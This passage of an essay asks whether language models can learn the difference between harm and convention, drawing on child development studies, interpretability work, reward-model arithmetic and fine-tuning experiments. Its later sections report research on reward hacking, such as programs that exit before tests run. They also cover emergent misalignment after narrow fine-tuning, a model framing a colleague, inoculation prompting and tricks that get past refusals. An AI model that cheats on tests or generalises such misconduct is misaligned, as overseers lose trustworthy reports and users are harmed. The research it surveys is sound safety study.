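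These experiments support the view that children can quickly learn moral rules from words. But the children also accepted a claim of harm that nothing in the picture supported, which shows a danger of learning this way. A child who lived among the aliens could have checked whether anybody minded the white faces, but this can't be checked from reports alone, and reports are all a language model has for nearly everything it reads about.

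The children's explanations are also a problem for Turiel's account. In the first experiment, children who had heard that the acts were disgusting mentioned disgust in only about 6 percent of their explanations. Across all the groups, children mostly said that the acts hurt somebody or were unfair, although they had seen no evidence of either. Rottman and colleagues think the children were probably making up plausible reasons afterward. If so, a child's statement that hitting is wrong because it hurts is poor evidence that she worked this out by watching someone cry, since she may only have learned which reasons sound good.

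Rottman and colleagues also take the talk of harm as a sign that the children saw the new rules as moral, not conventional. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the children invented the reasons, and nobody asked them whether the aliens' leader could allow the acts. Smetana's experiment with the made-up word "dool" fills part of this gap, because her participants separated moral from conventional acts based on a description. But the children in both studies, like the young vegetarians, already knew what being hurt is like, and needed words only to classify a new act.

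### One thing missing at a time

Nobody in these studies lacked more than a part of normal experience.

| People tested | What they lacked or had less of | What they still had |
|---|---|---|
| People born unable to feel pain | Physical pain | Other unpleasant feelings, other people's reactions, company, language |
| Autistic children who failed false-belief tests | A grasp of what others believe, and perhaps some response to distress | Pain, adults' corrections, language |
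| Psychopathic offenders | Much of the usual response to distress | Pain, years of correction, language |
| Seven-year-olds judging aliens | A visible victim in the case at hand | Everything else |

Moral learning may have several sources that can substitute for one another, as some genes do. Disabling one gene in a mouse sometimes has no apparent effect because another gene does the same job, but disabling both may kill the mouse. Similarly, a child who can't feel pain can see other people cry, and an offender who isn't moved by crying can listen to what people condemn. Their success in telling harm from convention shows that they could do without the one source they lacked, but it doesn't show that anyone could succeed if all of them were missing. We would expect this pattern if, as Dahl suggests, children rely on several sources that point to the same conclusion.

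On this evidence, physical pain and the sight of tears look helpful but not necessary. A memory of pain helps people recognize an injury when the victim doesn't react, and tears draw attention to harm that a child might otherwise miss. An inborn dislike of distress may be necessary for caring about victims, and it may help children learn the distinction early. But the evidence from the offenders makes it doubtful that an adult needs much of it just to tell harm from convention. No one has tested whether children need playmates. Having some negative feelings of one's own may well be necessary, but that is a guess, since nobody has found a person who has none.

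Language is the only source that everyone in the table had, partly because researchers test people by talking to them, which excludes anyone who can't follow a story. So the studies can't show that language is necessary or sufficient.

A language model lacks nearly everything in the last column except language and, after post-training, something like correction. The nearest human parallel is the patients who can't feel pain. They also learned about it from people who can, and they did as well as anyone when the researchers described the injuries in words. But a patient who is told that a burn is horrible can compare it with the worst things she has felt. No human case can show whether the words would mean enough to a learner with nothing to compare them with, so researchers have to put Turiel's questions to the models themselves.

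## Do language models tell harm from convention?

No published study seems to have put Turiel's questions to a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest studies have models rate odd and cruel behavior, ask them to predict what people find appropriate, or trace how a verdict forms inside a model. Their results suggest that models pick up information about the difference between harm and convention from text alone. Nobody has yet shown that models use this information as children do, to work out that a teacher can permit wearing pajamas but not punching someone.

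### Ratings of cruel and odd behavior

Eyal Aharoni had tested imprisoned offenders on the distinction, and he later came close to testing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. For *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) took five moral transgressions, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, and five conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, from his earlier research. They asked GPT-4 to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, which is close to the last of Turiel's questions. Then 286 American adults compared GPT-4's explanations with the best ones from 68 philosophy students, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

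The participants generally preferred GPT-4's explanations, more strongly for moral transgressions. On a scale where 5 would mean preferring GPT-4 every time, the median was 0.9 for moral transgressions and 0.4 for conventional ones. But the participants were judging how good the explanations were, and nobody asked GPT-4 whether a convention could be set aside with permission, such as whether a guest could wear a T-shirt to the funeral if the family didn't mind.

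*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes a test of Delphi, an older program built to give moral verdicts, on 16 harmless oddities such as putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. People rated these 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of them wrong. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 newer models short scenarios from the same collection. Most of them rated breaches of social norms at about zero on average. The exceptions came from Meta and xAI, whose models rated these breaches at least as severely as people did.

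So by 2025 most models no longer treated a strange habit as wrong. This is limited evidence that they can tell harm from convention, because one of the "social norms" scenarios is about somebody who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one. Unlike wearing pajamas to school, this breaks no rule that an authority could lift. If a model already rates an act at zero, its rating can't show whether permission makes a difference.

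Kirgis was testing moral foundations theory, Haidt's account of morality as a handful of separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Much of the research on models' moral views uses this theory. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, lists several questionnaires based on it, along with a test based on Kohlberg's stages. Haidt divides up morality differently from Turiel. His "authority" concern covers disrespect for people in charge, as when a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. It would matter to Turiel that the father could have given her permission. A model could therefore agree with people about all six concerns and still not know which rules an authority can suspend.

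### Predicting what people find appropriate

Models are very good at estimating what people think of everyday behavior. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Americans rated how appropriate each one was, from 0 to 9, and the models estimated the average rating. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 human participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 98 percent of them.

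The comparison favors the models, because they predicted the average rating while the people gave their own. Someone who thinks dancing on a bus is fine may know that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm as they see it. They also present the result as evidence of what a system can learn from language alone, but all four models had also been post-trained.

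The models tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because people had hymns and scripture in mind.

The rating scale also mixes harm with convention, since fighting and belching can both score low. The design includes a rough version of Turiel's question about other places, because shouting is presumably fine at a football game and bad in church, while fighting should get low ratings nearly everywhere. Researchers could check whether a model's estimates follow this pattern, although the paper doesn't break its results down by behavior. Even that check wouldn't fully separate harm from convention, because farting, which was also on the list, probably gets low ratings in most company without harming anyone.

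### The same machinery for cruelty and bad manners

Ratings show a model's answers but not how it reaches them. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini looked inside 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Seven were base models, which had only been pretrained, and the other seven were post-trained versions of those models. The researchers wanted to know whether a model has mechanisms specific to moral judgment or judges a theft in the same way as a rude remark.

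The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differed by only one to three tokens. For example, "Comforting a crying child at the playground" became "Mocking a crying child at the playground". In one etiquette pair, a guest either greets or avoids the host of a party. Other pairs were about prudence, taste or the quality of someone's reasoning, and a descriptive group involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category the researchers had intended. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four of the five agreed with the researchers about which version was better and about whether the difference was moral, a matter of some other norm, or neither. Moral pairs also had to be rated clearly moral, and the others hardly moral. That left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the four other standards and 40 were descriptive.

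The models then had to continue phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", with and without "morally". Liga and colleagues added up the probabilities a model gave to 14 approving words, such as "right", and subtracted the total for 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong". If comforting the child scored 0.6 and mocking the child scored −0.3, the model's preference for comforting would be 0.9.

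The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce this preference. They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Even the smallest Llama model in the study has 512 of them. The researchers ran a model on the phrase about mocking but replaced one head's output with its output for the phrase about comforting. If this made the model's response less disapproving, that head conveyed some of the difference between the two phrases. They repeated this for every head and calculated each one's share of the total effect.

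In each model, the researchers had already picked out the ten heads that stood out most on an earlier set of moral pairs compared with neutral ones. These heads' share of the effect was no larger for moral pairs than for pairs about manners or prudence, though it should have been if they were really moral heads. Their share for moral pairs, divided by their share for the other norms, averaged 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference. The ratios for each of the other standards separately, including etiquette, also fell in this range.

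Removing the heads led to the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the output of all ten with its average, so it carried no information about the particular phrase. When the prompt included "morally", this typically cut the models' preference by 23 percent for moral pairs and 28 percent for the other norms. Removing ten randomly chosen heads cut it by about 1 percent.

The heads aren't specific to rules and seem to help with telling good from bad more generally. Without the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect when the phrases were about winning or losing a raffle, where nobody has done anything right or wrong.

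### Knowing the category and using it

The models usually distinguished between different kinds of wrong, such as mocking a child and snubbing a host, even if they judged both with the same parts. The researchers gave each model five examples, then followed each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as morality and manners. The annotators' choice was the most probable for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time.

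Liga and colleagues also wrote 23 sets of phrases in which only the person at risk changed, such as driving off without fastening your child's seat belt or your own. For 84 percent of them, the models gave more probability to moral words when somebody else was at risk. Their judgments were also harsher when the risk was to others in 11 of 28 comparisons, and milder in none. So the models respond to who would get hurt, beyond just associating seat belts with safety.

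However, this knowledge has little effect on the models' verdicts. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, in which researchers can often find a pattern, called a direction, that corresponds to a particular idea. Liga and colleagues found the direction for moral words in the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, and either removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2 to 11 percent, and the other preferences fell by less or not at all.

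This looks rather like the theory Kelly and Stich defend, in which one system handles rules about violence, diet and burial alike. But a model hardly needed the category for this task. Mocking a crying child and avoiding your host are both bad, so a model can judge both correctly without distinguishing between the two kinds of bad behavior. The distinction matters when someone gives permission, because a host can excuse guests from saying hello but can't make it fine to mock a child. This experiment can't rule out that the category has a small effect on simple verdicts and a large one on questions about permission.

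The study has other limits. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. Only 22 pairs were about etiquette, and the moral pairs covered honesty, property and loyalty as well as harm. When the models chose between the two versions of a pair, labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than every random removal in only about half of the models. The shared machinery may therefore matter most when a model expresses its judgment in words like "good" and "wrong".

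### What text supplies before post-training

Comparing base and post-trained models gives the best evidence on what text alone can teach. Every base model Liga and colleagues tested could name the right standard for most phrases. Post-training also did little to change how the effect was spread across the heads. The correlation between a base model and its post-trained version was at least 0.88 in six of seven cases and 0.78 in the seventh.

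*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, studied three base models and no post-trained ones. For each of the six moral foundations, he trained a simple classifier to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, which also gave him a direction for that foundation. He then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The moral directions averaged 0.26, while the directions for a set of ordinary concepts averaged 0.013. So the models represented care, loyalty and the other foundations as distinct but related. In a model with copies saved from the start of its training, this pattern appeared early in pretraining, before the classifiers reached their full accuracy. But he compared moral sentences only with neutral ones, so his results don't show whether the models separate morality from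 convention.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did include social norms, and cite Turiel as the reason. They studied seven base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for care, they averaged a model's internal state over scenarios about care and subtracted its average over a contrasting set:

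direction for care = average state (care) − average state (contrast)

In part of the study, the researchers used breaches of social norms as the contrasting set. They could then measure how far a new text moved the model's state in this direction. They tried the method on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and report that the models separated the concerns much as people do. They say this structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training changes parts of it. Adding a direction to a model's internal state also shifted its moral answers in the expected way.

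This supports the view that a learner can pick up the difference from text. It is weaker evidence that models use the difference, because information about the category seems to be nearly everywhere inside them. Liga and colleagues could identify a phrase's standard 83 percent of the time from the output of their ten heads, and just as often from ten heads picked at random. They also found that a direction calculated only from non-moral norms changed moral verdicts, so a direction that shifts moral answers isn't necessarily specific to morality.

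Some apparent moral knowledge may just be a response to vocabulary. Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal state. The features that seemed to detect morality mostly responded to the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to phrases about cruelty, and they hardly responded to the phrases about cruelty once "morally" was removed.

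### A test with unfamiliar acts

The obvious way around this problem is to test models on new acts without using moral words. One precedent is *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which included a made-up summer camp rule against cannonballing into the pool because the splashing would ruin some art. One girl is so small that she never makes a loud sound when she jumps in, but she still makes a big splash. Anyone who understands the rule's purpose will see that it still applies to her.

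Language models can do much worse on moral problems when familiar cues are removed. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) first gave six models moral scenarios from published research, and people rated the models' answers as at least as good as those of non-experts. The researchers then used 12 unpublished scenarios with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words removed. On these, several of the models did worse than people at picking out what mattered morally. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

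The way researchers ask also matters, as Zhu and Seth Lazar, who also worked on the previous study, argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). They used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. Three leading models scored about 68 to 72 percent when they wrote an ordinary answer, but when they listed the points themselves, they included 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. Four small models included 81 to 86 percent this way. Either small models know nearly as much about moral considerations as large ones, or a long enough list will include most of the points. Short questions with definite answers would test Turiel's distinction better.

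A test of language models could also use the made-up act of fepping. In one story, older children at a camp fep the younger ones before lunch, and at lunch the younger ones carry their trays with one arm. In the other, the younger ones come to lunch with their caps on backward after the older children fep them. Neither story mentions pain, crying or anything being wrong. Each has two versions, one in which the head of the camp has banned fepping and one in which the head has allowed it. The model is then asked whether fepping is wrong. The table shows made-up results for a model that distinguishes harm from convention.

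| What happens after fepping | Probability of "wrong" if banned | Probability of "wrong" if allowed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children carry trays with one arm | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Younger children wear caps backward | 90% | 15% | 75 points |

The relevant measure is the difference between the two drops, which is 65 points here. A model that simply defers to the head of the camp would show large drops in both rows, so the difference would be close to zero. It would also be close to zero for a model that condemned everything, as the psychopathic offenders in Blair's study tended to do. Asking whether fepping would be wrong at another camp would test the other half of Turiel's pattern.

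A model could still pass by reacting to any sign of an injury. To check for this, researchers could add a third story in which the younger children had all had vaccinations that morning. They still carry their trays with one arm, but fepping is no longer the likely reason. A model that understands the story should now treat permission much as it does in the story about the caps, just as the preschoolers excused Tammy for eating her own cookie in front of a crying boy. The researchers would need many such stories, with the made-up words swapped around, and should also give them to people. Adults don't ignore permission completely when they judge harm, so a model shouldn't have to ignore it completely to pass.

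Researchers could give base models the same test by having them complete a sentence about whether fepping is wrong or fine, after a few worked examples on unrelated subjects to show the format. Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders would have to use open-weight ones. If a base model passed, that would show that text alone can teach this much of the distinction. If only the post-trained version passed, the examples and corrections in post-training probably contributed something, and researchers would have to find out which did.

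A model's failure to tell harm from convention would support those who think the distinction requires experience with victims or an inborn dislike of distress, but only if the model had understood the story. A small model may not infer that a child who carries a tray with one arm probably has a sore arm. Researchers could check by asking it why the children carry their trays that way.

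## What a single reward score can and cannot teach

If a language model could tell harm from convention only after post-training, it must have learned the difference during post-training. A reward score alone seems poorly suited to teaching this, because it is a single number for a whole answer and comes without a reason. The model can also draw on the words of the answer and what it learned in pretraining, so what it learns from a score depends partly on what it already knows.

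### Two faults with the same score

A user asks how to get even with a noisy neighbor. One answer suggests knocking on his door, and the other explains how to hurt him. Another user asks for a summary of a report. One answer follows the company's house style, and the other breaks it with exclamation marks. Suppose raters prefer the first answer in each pair 90 percent of the time.

Reward models usually convert such choices into scores with the following formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same request, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x:

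P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being the rater's choice, and A's chance rises toward 100 percent as its lead grows. Training adjusts the scores with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, applied here to the rater's choice. If raters choose the clean answer 90 percent of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the formula also gives 90 percent, which requires a gap of

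r_A − r_B = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The gap is 2.2 for both the neighbor and the exclamation marks. Someone who saw only these numbers couldn't tell which fault might have put a person in the hospital.

The gap reflects how consistently raters choose, not how much they care. If 99 percent of raters notice a stray exclamation mark, the gap is about 4.6. If a fifth of them overlook a subtle danger in some medical advice, the gap is only about 1.4. The formula also compares only answers to the same request. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about the neighbor would change none of its predictions, so comparing scores across the two requests may be meaningless. Raters asked to compare a harmful answer directly with an untidy one would presumably choose the untidy one nearly every time. But that would show only which fault they think is worse, not whether anyone could permit it.

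Next, the language model, called the policy at this stage, writes several answers to one request, and the reward model scores them. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Suppose the model writes three clean answers about the neighbor, which score 2.2 each, and a harmful one, which scores 0. The average is 1.65, so the clean answers get +0.55 each and the harmful one gets −1.65. (GRPO also rescales these differences, which doesn't matter here.) The program then adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to these numbers, making the clean answers more likely and the harmful one less likely. Four summaries, three scoring 2.2 and one with exclamation marks scoring 0, would produce the same numbers.

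If all four answers get the same score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes models that stopped changing for this reason after they had learned to cheat on nearly every programming problem. By the same logic, if a model already refuses every request to hurt a neighbor, further scores on those requests can't teach it why it should refuse.

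The two updates still change the parameters differently, because one makes a description of violence less likely and the other makes exclamation marks less likely. Each update therefore contains information about the kind of fault, but that information comes from the words of the answer and from what the model already associates with them.

### What changing the instructions could add

A reward model's score depends on the request and the instructions as well as the answer. If its training data show the same fault under different instructions, it can learn that breaking a style rule stops being a fault when the company drops the rule, but that harming a neighbor is a fault whatever the company says. In this made-up example, raters judge each pair of answers twice, once under the usual instructions and once after the company has said it doesn't mind the fault.

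| Fault in the worse answer | Prefer the clean answer, usual instructions | Prefer the clean answer, fault permitted | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the house style | 90% | 50% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Helps someone hurt a neighbor | 90% | 80% | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The gap for harm also shrinks a little in this example, because the adults whom Kelly and colleagues surveyed were more willing to accept harm that an authority had permitted. But the rows still differ clearly, so many scores together can convey the distinction even though a single score can't. A reward model that learned this difference would give something like Turiel's pattern of answers.

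For this, the comparisons have to include the same fault with and without permission, and the raters have to see the permission and take it into account. The comparisons also have to include cases in which somebody in charge permits real harm. Such cases may be rare outside users' attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and if they appear only there, the reward model may learn to distrust a certain style of request rather than to protect the neighbor. The comparisons also need to cover many different rules and harms. A thousand ratings of one exclamation mark would show that the company can permit exclamation marks, but not whether it can permit spanking. Developers publish too little about their comparison data for outsiders to know how often it meets these conditions.

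Developers could instead score harm and style separately, but then they would have drawn the distinction themselves. And if they added the two scores together before training the policy, the policy would again receive only one number.

Some early evidence suggests that models trained with reward can apply a moral idea that their instructions don't define. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked models questions that invited stereotypes, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, when the story didn't give the answer. Telling the largest model to avoid bias, and having it first think about how to do so, cut its bias score by 84 percent. The researchers didn't define bias for the model, relying instead on concepts it had already learned, presumably largely from human text.

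However, the same models followed the opposite instruction about as well. When the researchers asked for pronouns that avoided gender stereotypes, the largest model's choices had no correlation with the share of women in each occupation. When they asked it to match the employment statistics, the correlation was close to perfect. Ganguli and colleagues don't think it is clear which pattern is better, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would do harm when permitted. But it shows why skill at following instructions isn't enough. A model also has to learn which faults an instruction can't excuse, even though it should simply follow most of users' instructions.

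### A score from a bystander

During training, the person who complains about a bad answer is almost never the person it would hurt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) gives approval from a human overseer and the share of tests that a program passes as two examples of the signals developers train models on. The overseer is a bystander, and a failed test doesn't involve anybody. In the preschools that Nucci and Turiel observed, victims usually complained about moral transgressions, while mostly only adults responded to breaches of convention. The feedback a model gets about harm is therefore roughly like the feedback a child gets about convention.

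Without a victim present, the model lacks evidence about what permission can change. A punch can make a boy cry whether or not the teacher allows punching, but a rater who follows written guidelines may score answers differently when the guidelines change. If a company told its raters to reward answers that help people hurt their neighbors, and they complied, those answers would start to score well, just as answers with exclamation marks would if the house style changed to favor them. A learner that had only the scores would have good reason to think that the rules against helping people hurt others and against exclamation marks both hold only while the company keeps them.

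The model also misses harm that a rater can't foresee. Suppose a user asks how to kill weeds along a fence, and the answer recommends a spray that drifts next door and ruins the neighbor's vegetables. A rater who knows little about gardening sees a clear, friendly answer and gives it a high score. The neighbor discovers the damage a week later, but nobody adds this to the reward model's training data. A model trained this way may learn to avoid what looks harmful to raters, which is a mild version of the problem with Byrnes's robot, whose owner could reward only what he noticed.

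Children also learn about harm from bystanders, but a preschool teacher can point to the victim's injury. A rater can't do that by ranking two answers. The rater may well imagine the neighbor who could be harmed and choose on his behalf, but the model can't learn from the score that his interests influenced it.

Just giving the neighbor a button wouldn't solve this. If his complaint arrived as another low score, it would look the same as a complaint about exclamation marks. The feedback would also need to include the fact that the complaint came from the person affected, and ideally that he still complained even when the company had allowed the answer.

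Aydin and colleagues point out that a model begins to act only in post-training. It could have learned then how its actions affect people, but in the usual method it receives a score for what it wrote, and the episode ends before anyone has followed its advice.

### One refusal for many kinds of harm

Post-training teaches a model to give much the same refusal to requests that are bad for very different reasons. If the model had learned only that complying with some requests earns a low score, it wouldn't need a separate idea of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such an idea in three open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

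The researchers recorded each model's internal state at two points: at the last word of the user's request, and after the markers that end the user's turn and lead into the answer. They focused on cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. For example, one model refused to explain how to "strangle options", a way of trading on the stock market. At the end of the request, the internal states for such wrongly refused questions resembled those for other harmless requests. After the markers, they resembled those for requests the model refused. Harmful requests that a model accepted showed the reverse pattern. So the models seemed to represent whether a request was harmful before they determined whether to refuse it, and the two didn't always match.

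Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the first point and one for refusal at the second, by subtracting averages as Yu and colleagues did for care. In one of the Llama models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to the model's internal state could make it refuse harmless requests, so that result didn't yet show that the directions had different effects.

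The researchers therefore followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer was "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", but adding the harmfulness direction tended to change it to "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to make the model turn requests down, while the harmfulness direction affects whether it classifies them as harmful.

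Harmfulness directions also varied more than refusal directions across types of harm. In one model, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. We would expect this if the score had taught the model one response and the model had drawn its various reasons for that response from elsewhere.

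Zhao and colleagues then trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests too, but the internal measure of harmfulness barely changed. The internal measure of refusal apparently also changed little, so the training can't simply have erased refusal and left the idea of harm intact. Some tricks for getting around refusals also worked without making the request look harmless inside the model, although persuasive rewording sometimes did make it look harmless.

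These results give some support to the view that models learn more than a habit of refusing. But all three models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether the idea of harm came from text or from reward. The study also counted illegal activities as harmful, and a law can be a matter of convention. To test whether models distinguish harm from convention, researchers would have to include requests that break a rule without harming anyone and see whether the model's internal states for them resemble those for violent requests.

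### How a narrow fault spreads

Training a model to give bad answers in one area can make it behave badly in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, without warning them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

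*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) lists other narrow faults that have the same effect: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 percent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the effect is also uneven, with some questions drawing many more bad answers than others.

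A plausible explanation is that training the model to slip insecure code to trusting users also makes it more like a malicious character. The examples give no reason for this behavior, and in human writing, people who do such things are often malicious. Betley and colleagues tested this by keeping the code the same but having users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant.

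In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular but harmless tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treated the odd answers as a sign of bad intentions. This inference is strange but not absurd, since a person who claims to love out-of-tune recorders may be trying to annoy somebody. The result suggests that a model can fail to separate harm from bad taste when it learns, even if it can name the difference.

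These experiments trained models on written examples, without reward. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread of misbehavior after training with reward. Jose and Stastny reproduced it on a smaller scale by giving a Llama model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still earn the reward by cheating, for instance by making its program exit before the tests ran. Researchers call this reward hacking. The instructions described the tricks, and in most runs the model learned to use them. The resulting models were more likely to misbehave in other situations, such as when they could gain influence by framing a colleague for violating securities law.

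Jose and Stastny also changed what the model associated with cheating before any reward training, by training it on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. When the model later learned to cheat, it based its answers to unrelated ethical questions on consequences much more often. Learning to cheat without the documents made no meaningful difference to these answers, and the documents alone didn't have a similar effect. The reward was for passing the tests in every case, so this is good evidence that what a score teaches depends on the associations a model already has.

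### Permission to cheat

A child whose parents say she may cheat at cards tonight probably won't conclude that she is dishonest, or start stealing from her brother. A technique called inoculation prompting seems to work similarly for models. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when they use the model.

Wichers and colleagues tried this while training a small model on solutions written to pass only the visible test. When the training instructions asked for such solutions, the model later cheated less and solved more problems properly than one trained on the same solutions without the request. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, helped much less. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar method when training models with reward and found that the models still learned to cheat,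 but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct.

Jose and Stastny got the same result in five runs. They told the models that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The models cheated, but afterward they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. However, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

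The comparison with a child's grasp of conventions has some merit. Fooling a test in an exercise harms nobody if the developer really doesn't mind, much as wearing pajamas harms nobody on pajama day. A model that treats permitted cheating as innocent is therefore responding sensibly to the permission. Cheating earns the same score whether or not it is permitted, so the model has to learn the difference from the words that grant permission.

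But the method also works where there is no rule to suspend. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training instructions said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. Nobody had forbidden Spanish, so the instruction can't have worked by giving permission. Tan and colleagues think that an instruction that already accounts for a behavior makes the behavior less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less.

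The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" curbed the spread from insecure code, though it describes a character who would write such code rather than giving permission to write it. It also reduced the spread from reward hacking and from the odd tastes in music, so it had a similar effect on harmful and harmless behavior. Children understand permission differently, because a teacher's approval makes wearing pajamas fine but leaves hitting wrong.

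A model can also learn to respond to an instruction's wording more than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on another model's wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction saying that it gave obviously incorrect answers. Afterward, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the instruction said that it gave right answers. When GPT-4.1 was instead trained on its own wrong answers, this opposite instruction no longer had that effect, but the original instruction still produced misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time. This is relevant to reward training because there, too, a model learns from its own answers.

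Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code for teaching purposes also gave misaligned answers, about 7 percent of the time, when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports something similar with a made-up word that marked when bad behavior was expected. Putting the instruction in the negative often still brought the behavior back, though this varied a lot between training runs. A child who hears "today is not pajama day", by contrast, doesn't usually come in pajamas. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that the best predictor of whether a new instruction would revive the behavior was how closely the model's internal state resembled the one that the training instruction had produced.

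Models can even learn to treat harm as a matter of local custom. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, nearly 9 percent of its answers were misaligned. By the size principle, this is a reasonable inference, because all of the bad examples came from one setting. But the model is then treating harming people as acceptable in some places and not in others, which is how children think about customs such as wearing pajamas.

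Knowing that something is permitted may not be enough either. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterward the model described reward hacking favorably, even when someone argued against it. Yet when it learned to cheat for reward, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. On a combined measure where higher is worse, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents changed what the model said without breaking that link. They tested only one model on one set of problems, and used far less text than pretraining does. Still, a child who could explain why pajamas are allowed on pajama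 day presumably wouldn't feel like a troublemaker for wearing them.

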